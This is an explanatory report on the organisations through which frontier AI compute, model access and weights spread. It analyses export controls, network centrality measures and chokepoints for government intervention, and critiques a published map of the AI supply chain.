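# The Network That Spreads Frontier AI: Compute, Model Access and Points of Intervention

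## What moves through the network, and who passes it on

Frontier AI loosely means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. Only a few companies build such systems, and all of them depend on other firms. A developer trains its model on chips that one firm designed and another manufactured, usually in a data centre that belongs to a third, and buys some of its training data from specialists. It then sells access to the finished model, often through resellers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls this network of suppliers and customers the organisational AI supply chain.

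The same network spreads frontier capabilities to companies, governments and individuals that could not have built them. Some of these capabilities are dangerous in the wrong hands, so researchers and governments have proposed trying to slow their spread by acting on the few organisations through which most capabilities pass. A government could cut these organisations off, make them apply for licences or require them to monitor their customers.

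In ordinary talk, computing time, access to a model and a copy of a model are all called "AI", but a supplier who regrets handing one over is in a very different position depending on which it was.

### From the chip designer to the user

The supply chain for computing time starts with chip design. Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Estimates in the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* give Nvidia, a US chip designer, over 80% of the market for GPUs used in AI. Nvidia leaves the manufacturing to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Manufacturing is even more concentrated than design. The management of TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI) relied on its technology. TSMC needs lithography machines, which print the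 circuit patterns, from ASML in the Netherlands. No other firm has sold an equivalent for the latest generations of chips.

Server makers mount the finished chips in machines, and data centre operators connect thousands of these machines. An eight-chip Nvidia server draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), so a cluster of 20,000 chips needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. The cluster's owner is often a cloud company, which rents out computing over the internet. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud together hold over 60% of the global cloud market, according to the OECD. Smaller firms such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, known in the industry as neoclouds, mainly rent out AI chips.

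The model developer buys the hour of computing and uses it either for training, which produces the model, or for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Inference accounts for most computing across the industry. Developers and cloud providers often commit to each other. When Amazon invested a further $4 billion in the developer Anthropic in November 2024, Anthropic named Amazon Web Services its primary training partner.

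Suppose an accountant types a question into a bookkeeping program that has an AI assistant. The program's maker probably has no frontier model, so it forwards the question to a developer that does, through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. The maker may instead go through a reseller, which holds the account with the developer and charges its own customers for access. The developer's model runs on a chip that may well belong to a cloud company, and the answer comes back the same way.

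The accountant sees almost none of this. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes users as having little view of what happens upstream of the product they use. Developers can know just as little about users, since a developer that sells to a reseller does not automatically learn who is using the model.

Data vendors and model repositories fall slightly outside this chain. Vendors such as Scale AI and Mercor supply developers with training material. Repositories such as Hugging Face store models that their makers have published for anyone to download. Most of the large companies fill more than one role in the chain. Google, for example, designs AI chips, runs data centres, trains the Gemini models and sells them to the public.

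### Nodes, edges and hubs

In the terms of network theory, each organisation is a node and each link between two organisations is an edge, which usually runs from supplier to recipient. Cen and colleagues write the network as a graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of organisations and E is the set of edges. If u supplies v with chips, data, computing time or a model, the pair (u, v) belongs to E, and u is upstream of v and v is downstream of u. The descendants of u are all the organisations that can be reached from u by following edges from supplier to recipient, and what u does can affect all of them. Partnerships and rivalries have no direction, so each is represented by two edges, one each way.

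Some companies in the network supply each other, so neither is clearly upstream or downstream. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave, which fills its data centres with Nvidia's chips. Through to 2032, Nvidia must also buy any capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell.

A hub is a node with far more links than most, but a company can be indispensable without being one. ASML sells its most advanced machines to only a handful of chipmakers, yet every manufacturer of AI accelerators depends on those machines.

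An intermediary is an organisation that passes on computing time or model access it did not produce. A broker that leases servers from a cloud company and rents them to somebody else is an intermediary, while the cloud company that owns the servers is a supplier. Hopkins and colleagues also use the word for firms that process data or fine-tune and monitor models.

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first holders to others. Measuring it means finding out who has gained the capability and how long after the first holder they gained it.

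### Four ways to obtain a capability

An organisation that wants a frontier capability can own the chips, rent them, query a model that someone else runs, or get a copy of the model.

Owning chips gives the most independence, and the United States has restricted this route the longest. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control arm of the US Commerce Department, introduced controls on the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and it has revised them several times since. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes their purpose as restricting China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its military.

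The controls sort chips largely by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers therefore has a TPP of 4,800. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200, can qualify for case-by-case review for export from the US to China. BIS presumes it will refuse applications to export faster chips there.

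A company that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this practice, known as remote access, as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving the hardware. For some years Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand as importers of such chips. BIS now maintains that such renting was always unlawful, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for large-scale cases.

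Any control on renting depends on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a supplier establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the service. Ownership matters because a customer with an address in Singapore may belong to a parent company in China.

Customers need neither their own chips nor a copy of a model to query it. They pay for API access and receive answers, while the developer keeps the weights, which are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of such arrangements. Some models are open to the public only through an app, others through an API, and a few developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the customer's own data. In all of these arrangements, the developer can refuse a request or close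 an account.

The fourth route is copying. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so with its R1 model in January 2025, and OpenAI with two models that August. Someone could also steal the weights of a closed model, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Training data can also be published or stolen. A developer can partly copy a model through distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" so that the student picks up some of the teacher's abilities.

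These routes are more often combined than used alone. Someone who has chips still needs data, know-how and a model to run. Distillation requires queries to an existing model, then chips to train a new one on the responses. Someone who has a model's weights needs far less hardware to run it than its developers needed to train it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* estimates that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, while training and deploying an advanced model typically takes tens of thousands. A limit on chips that would stop a rival developer from training a model may therefore have little effect on a small group that has downloaded the weights.

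### What a supplier can take back

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it prevents another's. An hour on an H200 chip is rival because nobody else can use the chip while one company's training run occupies it. If the cloud provider closes that company's account, the next hour goes to someone else. It is also easy to exclude people from using the chip, because whoever houses it controls its power and network connection.

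Model weights, by contrast, are a file, and DeepSeek's R1 works as well for the ten-thousandth person who downloads it as for the first. If Hugging Face took the file down, existing copies would still work, and anyone who had one could pass it on. Even so, Bengio and colleagues regard removal from the big hosting sites as a significant barrier for many casual misusers, though a weak one for anyone determined.

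So the effect of a cut-off depends on what has already gone through before it comes.

| Route | What a cut-off ends | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Owning chips | Further deliveries | The chips, until newer ones outclass them |
| Renting chips | All further use | Any model already trained on them |
| Querying a model | All further answers | Saved answers, and any model trained on them |
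| Obtaining a copy | Further downloads from that source | The copy, and the means to duplicate it |

The second and third rows are hard to regulate because customers can use rented compute to train a model, or use a model's answers to train another through distillation. Either way, they end up with weights that can be copied. A supplier can stop the service at any time, but if it discovers the problem six months late, it can only hinder further training and can do nothing about a model the customer already has.

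### What "dangerous" and "slow" mean

The argument for intervening at a few nodes developed around computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* bases it on four properties: large clusters are hard to hide, their owners can deny people access, officials can count chips and measure their performance, and very few firms make the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) extends the argument to cloud companies, which could protect developers' intellectual property, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce rules against violators. It describes this approach as more precise than a ban on shipping chips. These reasons do not easily apply to weights, data or outputs. The first paper acknowledges this, noting that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

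"Dangerous" covers, above all, help with serious cyber-attacks and with biological or chemical weapons. There is some evidence for both concerns. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. Someone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards much more easily, because further training can undo them. The chip controls were meant to address a different problem, the military strength of a large state. A state needs chips in bulk to train its own frontier models, whereas a criminal group might need only unmonitored API access or a copy of a model's weights.

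Slowing the spread of a capability only delays it, because training gets cheaper and the capability spreads even if nobody leaks or sells anything. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), cheaper training lets more actors afford a given level of performance (the access effect) and gives every actor more performance for the same money (the performance effect). In the paper's illustration, the biggest spender reaches a capability first, and a developer with a moderate budget reaches it later, by which time the leader has moved well ahead. Closing all four routes would not stop this process, at least for anyone who already has a reasonable stock of chips.

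The existing delay is short. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models on prominent benchmarks. A few extra months would therefore be a substantial gain, provided somebody used them, for instance to repair vulnerable software or tighten the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

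## How to tell which organisations matter most

How many months a government gains depends partly on which organisations it acts on. Network researchers have several standard ways of ranking nodes, and the rankings often differ. In their public map of the AI supply chain, Cen and colleagues find that Google ranks first on two measures, OpenAI on a third and Nvidia on a fourth. The rankings differ because each measure captures something different, and none of the usual measures shows which organisation's loss would hurt a particular customer.

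A small invented network makes the differences easier to see. A source of computing power, S, supplies a large cloud company, A, and a small one, B. A serves five ordinary customers and a reseller, R. B serves only R. R in turn serves T, a developer under government restrictions, which neither cloud may supply directly. The routes from supplier to recipient are:

- S → A → five ordinary customers
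- S → A → R → T
- S → B → R → T

That makes ten organisations and ten links. The government wants to keep computing power from T and has to decide where to step in.

### Counting links and paths

The simplest measure is degree, which the network researcher Borgatti, in *The Key Player Problem*, defines as the number of nodes that a node is directly linked to. In a directed network like this one it is the number of suppliers plus the number of recipients:

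deg(v) = in(v) + out(v)

A has one supplier and six recipients, so its degree is 7. R has a degree of 3, S and B have 2 each, and T and the five customers have 1 each. Degree is easy to calculate and useful for finding hubs, but it counts only direct links, so R's degree would still be 3 if T had a hundred other suppliers.

Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest route between two others. Brandes (2001), in *A Faster Algorithm for Betweenness Centrality*, gives this formula, which needs only minor changes for directed networks:

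b(v) = Σ σᵢⱼ(v) / σᵢⱼ

Here σᵢⱼ is the number of shortest paths from node i to node j, and σᵢⱼ(v) is the number of those that pass through v. The sum covers all pairs of other nodes connected by a path. A lies on the only path from S to each of the five customers, which gives it 5 points. There are two shortest paths from S to R, one through A and one through B, and the same is true from S to T. A and B each get half a point for each of these two pairs, so A's betweenness is 6 and B's is 1. R scores 3, because every path to T from S, A or B goes through it.

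For S and T, the only pair that matters here, R scores 1 and A scores a half. A's total of six points makes it look twice as important as R, but five of those points come from customers the government has no objection to.

In a star network, where every other node has a single link to the centre, the hub is also a chokepoint, because every route between the other nodes passes through it. According to *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality*, the sociologist Linton Freeman observed in 1979 that degree and betweenness both reach their maximum at the centre of a star. When there is a second route, such as the one through B, the best-connected node may not be a chokepoint, though people easily assume it is.

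### Measuring position

PageRank, which Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, gives a node credit for having links from other well-linked nodes. Imagine someone who wanders through the network by following links at random and occasionally jumps to a node chosen by chance. A node's PageRank is the share of time the walker spends there:

p(v) = (1 − d)/n + d Σ p(u)/out(u)

Here n is the number of nodes, and d, usually 0.85, is the chance that the walker follows a link instead of jumping. The sum covers every node u that links to v. A node with no outgoing links counts as linking to every node, including itself.

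If the walker goes from supplier to recipient, T comes first with 0.20 and R second with 0.16, while A and B tie on 0.09. If it goes from recipient to supplier, S comes first with 0.33 and A second with 0.26, and T drops to the bottom with the five customers. So a PageRank table means little unless the reader knows which way the arrows ran. Even then, a high score shows only that a company is linked to influential companies, and others may still be able to do without it.

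De Bacco, Larremore and Moore (2017), in *A physical model for efficient ranking in networks*, add that methods based on random walks tend to give high scores to a few nodes and reveal little about the rest. Their alternative, SpringRank, places every node on a vertical scale. It treats each link as a spring that is at rest when the supplier sits exactly one unit above the recipient, and it looks for the positions that leave the least total tension:

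H = ½ Σ Aᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ − 1)²

In this formula, sᵢ is the position of node i, and Aᵢⱼ is the number of links from i to j. Only the distances between nodes matter, so the positions are usually shifted to average zero. In a network with loops, such as one where a chip designer invests in a cloud company that buys its chips, no arrangement leaves every spring at its natural length, so the method finds the best compromise.

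The invented network doesn't have this problem. S scores 1.7, A and B score 0.7, R and the five customers score −0.3, and T scores −1.3, with every spring at rest. These scores accurately show who is upstream of whom, but they put the large cloud level with the small one, and the reseller level with five companies that resell nothing. SpringRank measures height in the supply chain, and a supplier high in the chain can still have rivals at the same level.

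### Cutting T off

A cut vertex, or cutpoint, is a node whose removal splits a network into more separate pieces. R and A are both cut vertices, because T has no supplier other than R, and A's five customers have no supplier other than A. The government therefore needs to ask a narrower question, which is whether every path from S to T passes through the node. Every path passes through R, but the path S → B → R → T avoids A. Closing R would cut T off and harm nobody else, while closing A would harm five bystanders and leave T with a supplier.

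So far every link has counted the same, however much it carries. Freeman, Borgatti and White (1991) objected to this in *Centrality in valued graphs*, and also to the assumption that things travel only by the shortest path. They were thinking of information passing between people, but computing time can also take an indirect route. They gave each link a capacity and calculated how much of the maximum flow between two nodes depends on a third.

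Suppose the capacities, in thousands of chip-hours a month, are these:

- S to A: 500
- S to B: 50
- A to R: 60
- B to R: 30
- R to T: 80

No link can carry more than its capacity, and each company in the middle passes on exactly what it receives. To find the most that T can get, look for cut sets, which are sets of links whose removal leaves no path from S to T. The capacity of a cut set is the sum of the capacities of its links. The link from R to T is a cut set on its own, with a capacity of 80. The two links into R form another, with 60 + 30 = 90, and the two links out of S a third, with 550. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson proved that the maximum flow always equals the capacity of the smallest cut set:

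maximum flow from S to T = minimum, over all cut sets, of the summed capacities

T therefore receives 80. Without A, it receives 30, because only B's link to R is left. Without B, it receives 60, and without R, it receives nothing.

| Organisation | Degree | Betweenness | PageRank (supplier to recipient) | SpringRank | T's supply without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (source) | 2 | 0 | 0.07 | 1.7 | 0 |
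| A (large cloud) | 7 | 6 | 0.09 | 0.7 | 30 |
| B (small cloud) | 2 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.7 | 60 |
| R (reseller) | 3 | 3 | 0.16 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Each ordinary customer | 1 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.3 | 80 |
| T (restricted developer) | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | −1.3 | n/a |

Cut sets consist of links, so they also show that a government need not close a whole company. If it orders A to stop supplying R, T's supply falls to 30, just as it would if A shut down, but the five customers lose nothing. This works only if A knows which of its customers is passing computing power on to T.

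Flow calculations of this kind suit rival goods, such as hours on a chip. Borgatti (2005), in *Centrality and Network Flow*, sorts flows partly by whether a thing moves from one node to the next or leaves a copy behind, and argues that a measure is only as good as its fit with the flow. Sharing a model's weights leaves a copy behind, so a link's capacity hardly matters. If S were handing out weights, one download through B would give T everything it could have had from A. For copyable goods, a partial cut only helps if it comes before the first copy gets through.

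### Choosing several organisations at once

Governments seldom act on just one company, and picking the top few from a ranking is a poor way to choose a group. Borgatti calls choosing the right group the key player problem and divides it in two. The first version is to find the set of nodes whose removal would most disrupt the network. The second is to find the set that can reach as many of the remaining nodes as possible, whether to spread something or to monitor them.

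Scores mislead in two ways. First, a high scorer may not matter for the purpose at hand. In one of Borgatti's diagrams, removing the node that ranks first on every measure he considers leaves the network connected, while removing a lower-ranked node breaks it into five pieces. Second, high scorers may be redundant. Two nodes may each score highly because they connect the same third parties, so removing both achieves little more than removing one.

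The invented network has this problem. A and R have the two highest scores for both degree and betweenness, but closing A after R takes nothing more from T. If the government cannot close R, the best pair to close is A and B, because T keeps a supply unless both clouds are closed. Yet B has a degree of only 2 and a betweenness of only 1.

The best organisations to monitor in the example are A and R, even though closing them made little sense. Every other organisation deals directly with at least one of them, and a government that could see both sets of records would see every transaction except the one between S and B.

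Borgatti found similar differences in real data. In a network of 63 suspected terrorists, he looked for the three people whose isolation would break up the group most, and for the three who together could reach everyone within two links. Only two people were in both sets. The sets can also differ in size. In a network of drug users in Hartford, Connecticut, isolating two people would divide the main group of 193 into nearly equal halves, but health workers would have to train 14 people to reach just over half of that group.

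There is no simple formula for finding the best set. Borgatti's method starts with a random set and swaps members for outsiders as long as each swap improves the result, then repeats this from dozens of other starting points. The free software package *keyplayer* does this kind of search on a list of nodes and links.

The search is only as good as its definition of success, however. One of Borgatti's measures of disruption is the share of pairs of nodes that can no longer reach each other:

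F = 1 − Σ sₖ(sₖ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of nodes left and sₖ is the size of each connected piece. If we ignore the direction of links, closing A separates 30 of the 36 remaining pairs, so F is 0.83. Closing R separates only 8, so F is 0.22. A program that maximises fragmentation would therefore choose to close A, which would leave T with 30,000 chip-hours a month. Fragmentation may be the right goal against a conspiracy, where breaking any link helps, but most links in an industry are legitimate business, and breaking them does harm.

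### What the rankings omit

A map drawn from public documents usually shows that a link exists, but little about how much passes along it. Cen and colleagues give a link more weight when more relationships appear in their sources, and they say that this differs from market strength. A trial of ten servers and a contract for a hundred thousand chips can look alike. In the example, A and B look like equally good routes to T if capacities are left out, even though A's link to R has twice the capacity of B's.

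A map may also not show whether two suppliers sell the same thing or different things. In the example, A and B both sell computing time, so each can partly replace the other. If B sold training data instead, R might need both suppliers, and closing B could stop the work altogether, even though B is tiny. An analyst can reduce this problem by drawing a separate network for each input, though someone still has to judge which inputs a developer could manage without.

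Spare capacity is harder to see. B can receive 50 from S but can pass only 30 on to R, which leaves up to 20 idle. If the government closes A, T's supply drops to 30, then rises to 50 as soon as B and R sign a bigger contract. The maximum-flow calculation uses the links as they are on one day, but companies that lose a supplier have a strong incentive to change them.

The measures above also leave out how long such changes take. A replacement reseller needs an account with a cloud company and must be willing to serve T, which might take weeks to arrange. A replacement for a large cloud needs buildings, electricity and thousands of chips, which would take longer to assemble unless another company already has them idle.

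These calculations also leave out the law. A node can be central by every measure and still be useless as a point of intervention if nobody can make it act. The government may have authority over A but none over R, which could be registered in a country that does not cooperate. Or it may be able to fine R but have no way of collecting the money.

Finally, some links are missing from the map. Private deals do not appear in public documents, and Cen and colleagues drop any organisation that appears in fewer than three rows of their data. This sensibly filters out names that a language model misread or invented, but it could also remove a small reseller that few documents mention. Suppose the contract between B and R is secret. Every route to T on the map then runs through A, so a government that closed A would expect T's supply to stop, but T would still get 30 through the secret contract.

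### A test for chokepoints

A chokepoint is a node that a flow must pass and that cannot be replaced quickly. Four questions help to decide whether an organisation is one, and whether acting on it would be worthwhile:

- Share of the flow: how much of the target's supply would stop? This is 1 − f′/f, where f is the supply now and f′ the supply without the organisation. It comes to 62.5% for A, 25% for B and 100% for R.
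- Time to replace: how long would the target need to find the same supply elsewhere?
- Harm to others: how much would customers lose who are no concern of the government's?
- Reachability: can the government identify the organisation, and does it have the legal power to make it comply?

The first two questions should be answered together, because the target's total loss is roughly the monthly shortfall multiplied by the number of months it lasts. Suppose T needs one month to find another reseller. T then loses 80,000 chip-hours if R is closed. Suppose also that R would need a year to replace A, and that B leases out its idle capacity at once. If A is closed, T then loses 30,000 chip-hours a month for twelve months, or 360,000 in all. Losing A does T more damage than losing R, even though A accounts for less of the flow, only because A is harder to replace. Closing A would still harm ordinary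 customers more than closing R would, since A has at least 440 of its 500 units available for its five ordinary customers.

Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, is a US company and so within easy reach of US export controls. Replacing it would probably be slow, because rival designers would need more of TSMC's production. Closing Nvidia would hurt almost everyone in the industry, but a government can forbid sales to particular buyers instead. Nvidia is therefore close to being a true chokepoint for a state that needs new chips in bulk, and TSMC is closer still. Nvidia is not a chokepoint for a small group that wants to run a model it has already downloaded, because the group can rent the few dozen chips it needs or buy them second-hand.

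Each of the three largest cloud companies is a weaker candidate on its own than its size suggests. A customer that Amazon turns away can try Microsoft and Google, then the neoclouds. Whether it succeeds depends on who has chips to spare, so even a medium-sized provider may be hard to replace in a shortage, while hardly any provider is in a glut. Market share is only a rough guide because it measures sales to all customers, and a restricted developer may get all its compute from one provider. The three companies together make a better candidate than any of them alone, for the same reason that A and B did. If all three must refuse the same customers, those customers are left with under 40% of the market, though that includes providers abroad that may not have to follow the rule.

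The small reseller, R, is the hardest of the three to judge. Closing it may cut off its customer's entire supply while affecting few other people. But another reseller can probably replace it before long, so a government that closes resellers one at a time may have to keep doing so indefinitely. Resellers can also be hard to find. R may be missing from any public map, and it may have been registered only last month under an unfamiliar name. The customer records of A and B are the most likely place to find a trace of it, so the large cloud may be the only way to find R, even though the cloud itself is a poor choice to close.

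## What the public map of AI organisations shows

To apply these measures to the real industry, researchers need a list of its organisations and the links between them. In 2023 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues published Ecosystem Graphs, which connected AI models with the datasets, tasks and organisations behind them. Others charted single platforms such as Hugging Face. Cen and colleagues, a team that includes Bommasani, think these efforts captured only some of the relationships that matter. Their map covers November 2022 to October 2026. The data are public, and the program that collects them still runs regularly.

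### Building the map

Cen and colleagues started from 36 "seeds", most of them companies that provide AI models. The seeds include OpenAI and Google, small developers such as Reka and Krutrim, and Nvidia, Huawei, Snowflake and Hugging Face. For each seed and each month, a program ran eight Google searches that combined the seed's name with words such as "partnership", "deal", "investment" or "licensing". Two searches covered the whole web, and six covered TechCrunch, VentureBeat and Yahoo Finance. The eight searches could return at most 60 results in total per seed per month.

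A language model then read each page twice and listed every relationship it found between two named actors, with a one-sentence description and a quotation as evidence. Afterwards, it labelled each relationship by type, direction and status (established, proposed or ended). The most useful type for studying diffusion is "provision", which covers sales, hosting, licences and access.

After discarding irrelevant and unclear entries, the team had 100,079 relationships between 15,406 names. They merged variants of the same name, so that DeepMind, Alphabet and Gemini all became Google, and dropped actors with fewer than three entries. If several documents reported the same type of relationship between the same two actors in one month, they counted it once. This left 4,520 actors and 37,472 edges.

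To check the results, they compared 50 random entries with their sources and confirmed the article title, both names, the type and the status for 45. They could not check four, for instance because the page had disappeared, and one listed a completed investment as proposed. One error in the 46 entries they could check is encouraging, but with a sample this small, the true error rate could be as high as about 11%. The check did not cover the direction of the relationships, on which several of the rankings depend, and it could not reveal relationships that the searches had missed.

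### The leading companies

The table shows six large companies in the network of established business relationships, which include supply, investment, ownership and partnership. Betweenness is scaled from 0 to 1. The last column gives the number of organisations reachable from each company in two steps downstream.

| Company | Degree | Betweenness | PageRank | Reached in two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
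| Google | 1,345 | 0.163 | 0.044 | 1,773 |
| Nvidia | 1,163 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 1,817 |
| Microsoft | 1,031 | 0.115 | 0.034 | 1,737 |
| OpenAI | 981 | 0.086 | 0.051 | 1,569 |
| Anthropic | 771 | 0.071 | 0.041 | 1,598 |
| Amazon | 522 | 0.040 | 0.014 | 1,660 |

Google leads on degree and betweenness, OpenAI on PageRank and Nvidia on reach. Google leads partly because the map merges several names into one node, which covers a chip designer, a cloud company and a model developer. Nvidia's lead on reach is slight. Amazon has fewer than half as many links as Nvidia but reaches almost as many organisations, because in a network this dense most large companies reach the same customers within two steps. When Cen and colleagues keep only provision links, Google reaches 1,019 organisations, Amazon 1,018 and Nvidia 1,017.

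Incoming links raise an organisation's PageRank score, so OpenAI's first place probably has as much to do with its investors and suppliers as with its customers. The direction of the links also varies. A provision link runs from supplier to recipient, but the language model was instructed to draw a "one-sided dependency", where one company builds on another's product, from the dependent company to the supplier. SK hynix's use of Nvidia software, for example, appears as an arrow from SK Group to Nvidia. The ranking in the table includes both types, and the published method describes no step that reverses the dependency arrows. The provision-only ranking avoids this problem and is the safer guide to who supplies whom.

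SpringRank, which measures how far upstream an organisation is in the supply chain, gives a very different ranking. For provision links, TSMC comes first with a score of 1.60, followed by the chip company Groq, the infrastructure companies Crusoe, GMI Cloud and IREN, and the chip designer Broadcom. Buyers such as the US and Indian governments and Uber are at the bottom. This order fits what is known about the industry and highlights suppliers that the other measures miss. But ASML, whose machines TSMC cannot do without, appears in none of the paper's ranking tables. The relationships that Cen and colleagues quote for ASML concern its investment in the French developer Mistral and its collaboration with that company.

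The choice of seeds affects these results more than anything else. All fifteen companies in the paper's main ranking by degree are seeds, as are all fifteen in the provision-only version. Being a seed does not guarantee a high rank, since the program also searched for Numenta and LightOn every month and neither comes close. But a company that is not a seed enters the map only if it appears on a page that the program found by searching for another company. CoreWeave is one of OpenAI's three main sources of computing power, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, yet it appears in none of the map's ranking tables. The rankings can therefore show which of the 36 seeds are best connected, but companies outside the seed list may be just as important.

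### Compute, data and models compared

To measure concentration, Cen and colleagues give each company a share of all the links in a slice of the network. They then calculate two standard measures of inequality. The Gini coefficient is 0 if all shares are equal and approaches 1 as a few companies take nearly everything. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = Σ sᵢ²

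The reciprocal of the HHI, 1/HHI, is the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. The last column below shows this number divided by the number of companies in the slice.

| Slice | Companies | Gini | 1/HHI | 1/HHI per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 18.4 | 2.5% |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 38.2 | 6.8% |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 27.6 | 2.3% |

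Data is the least concentrated slice on every measure. Compute is the most concentrated by Gini and by 1/HHI, but the model slice is slightly more concentrated relative to its size. By 1/HHI, compute is equivalent to about 18 equal-sized companies and data to about 38. This absolute number matters more to a government than the relative measure, because a government has to deal with individual companies.

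These numbers are on a different scale from ordinary market shares. Every link has two ends, so a company that supplied everyone else would hold only half of the link ends, with its customers holding the rest, and 1/HHI would be about 4 instead of 1. A score of 18.4 is therefore closer to monopoly than the same score would be for ordinary market shares.

The 1/HHI of 27.6 for models is evidence of a concentrated market, but not of good coverage. Cen and colleagues argue that it suggests both a concentrated market and fairly good coverage because it is below the number of seeds, 36. If the seeds were equally prominent and linked only to each other, 1/HHI would be 36. If they linked only to outsiders with one link each, it would be about 140. The actual figure is lower than either, so a few seeds must attract far more links than the rest, which the list of seeds alone would not produce. But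 a search that found the famous companies and missed most of the others would also give a low figure.

### Is concentration rising?

Cen and colleagues also measured concentration over three-month periods from December 2022 to June 2026. They report that the Gini coefficient, the share of links held by the top 10% of companies and 1/HHI all rose overall, and conclude that the network is becoming more concentrated. But by their definition, a higher 1/HHI means a more equal distribution.

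Both can be true. For example, there might at first be ten companies, two with 30 links each and eight with 5 each. Later there might be a hundred companies, ten with 30 links each and ninety with 1 each.

| Measure | Ten companies | A hundred companies |
|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Share of the top 10% | 30% | 77% |
| 1/HHI | 5.0 | 16.7 |

The Gini coefficient rises because many newcomers have hardly any links. The top 10% has grown from one company to ten, so its share rises too. The HHI falls because it squares each company's share, which makes it depend mainly on the largest, and each leader's share has fallen from 30% to under 8%. The gap between large and small companies has widened, but there are more large companies.

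If the text describes the real trend correctly, something similar has probably happened in AI. The number of organisations in the map grew steadily over the period, most sharply around the end of 2024. Such a change would make it harder to control diffusion through a few hubs. The leaders would still have far more links than everyone else, but a government would need to act on more of them to cover the same share of links.

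### Bridges between groups

A hub matters more if it connects groups that have few other links between them. Cen and colleagues looked for such groups with the Louvain algorithm, which sorts nodes so that members of a group have more links with each other than chance would produce. One of the largest groups contains OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank. Another contains DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. It also includes the United States, probably because the map counts regulation as a link and US rules on Chinese companies produce many such links.

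In the compute slice, Nvidia has 165 neighbours in other groups. AMD is second with 48, followed by Microsoft and Google with 46 each. The model slice is closer at the top, with OpenAI at 213, Google at 177 and Anthropic at 168. In the data slice, Google leads with 67, ahead of OpenAI with 40.

Compute seems to have one dominant bridge and models at least three. Some of the gap between Nvidia and AMD must arise because Nvidia is a seed and AMD is not. TSMC, which is not a seed either, has 27 neighbours in other groups, one fewer than OpenAI, but like ASML it matters far more than its number of links suggests.

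Cen and colleagues infer that the network is sensitive to the failure of its bridges. This is plausible, but the count alone is not enough to show it. About 55% of edges run between groups, so most groups probably have many connections to the rest of the network. Even a company with many outside neighbours may therefore be redundant.

The direct test would be to delete a company from the graph and measure how disconnected the remaining organisations become. Neither the five main analyses nor the appendices report such a test. Anyone could try it with the public data, for instance by deleting Nvidia from the compute slice and counting the developers with no remaining path to a chip designer. Links to AMD or Google would probably keep many developers connected, but the result would not show whether AMD or Google had enough chips to sell them.

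### What a link stands for

The map counts reports, not amounts, so ByteDance's plan to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026, if the US allowed the sale, is a single edge. The map also has a data link from Meta to TechCrunch, because Meta sent the news site information about Meta's use of customers' images in training. Reported amounts can also differ. In February 2026, reports of Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI ranged from roughly $20 billion to "up to $100 billion".

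The map counts a relationship again in each month it is reported. Investment between Microsoft and OpenAI is reported in all 48 months, partnership in 47 and provision in 39, which makes at least 134 edges for what is essentially one alliance. The concentration figures add up these monthly edges, so they partly measure how often journalists mention a company.

A link on the map can also omit an intermediary. One runs directly from OpenAI to ByteDance, but according to its description, ByteDance gets access through a licence from Microsoft Azure. A government that relied on the link alone would approach OpenAI, although Microsoft holds ByteDance's account.

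Other intermediaries are missing altogether. The program searched in English, from San Francisco, and only six of the 36 seeds are Chinese. It looked for words that companies use in announcements, and a broker who rents out servers on behalf of a restricted customer has no reason to announce anything. The three-entry filter would probably remove even a broker that appeared in only one article, since two readings of a page usually produce only two entries for a relationship.

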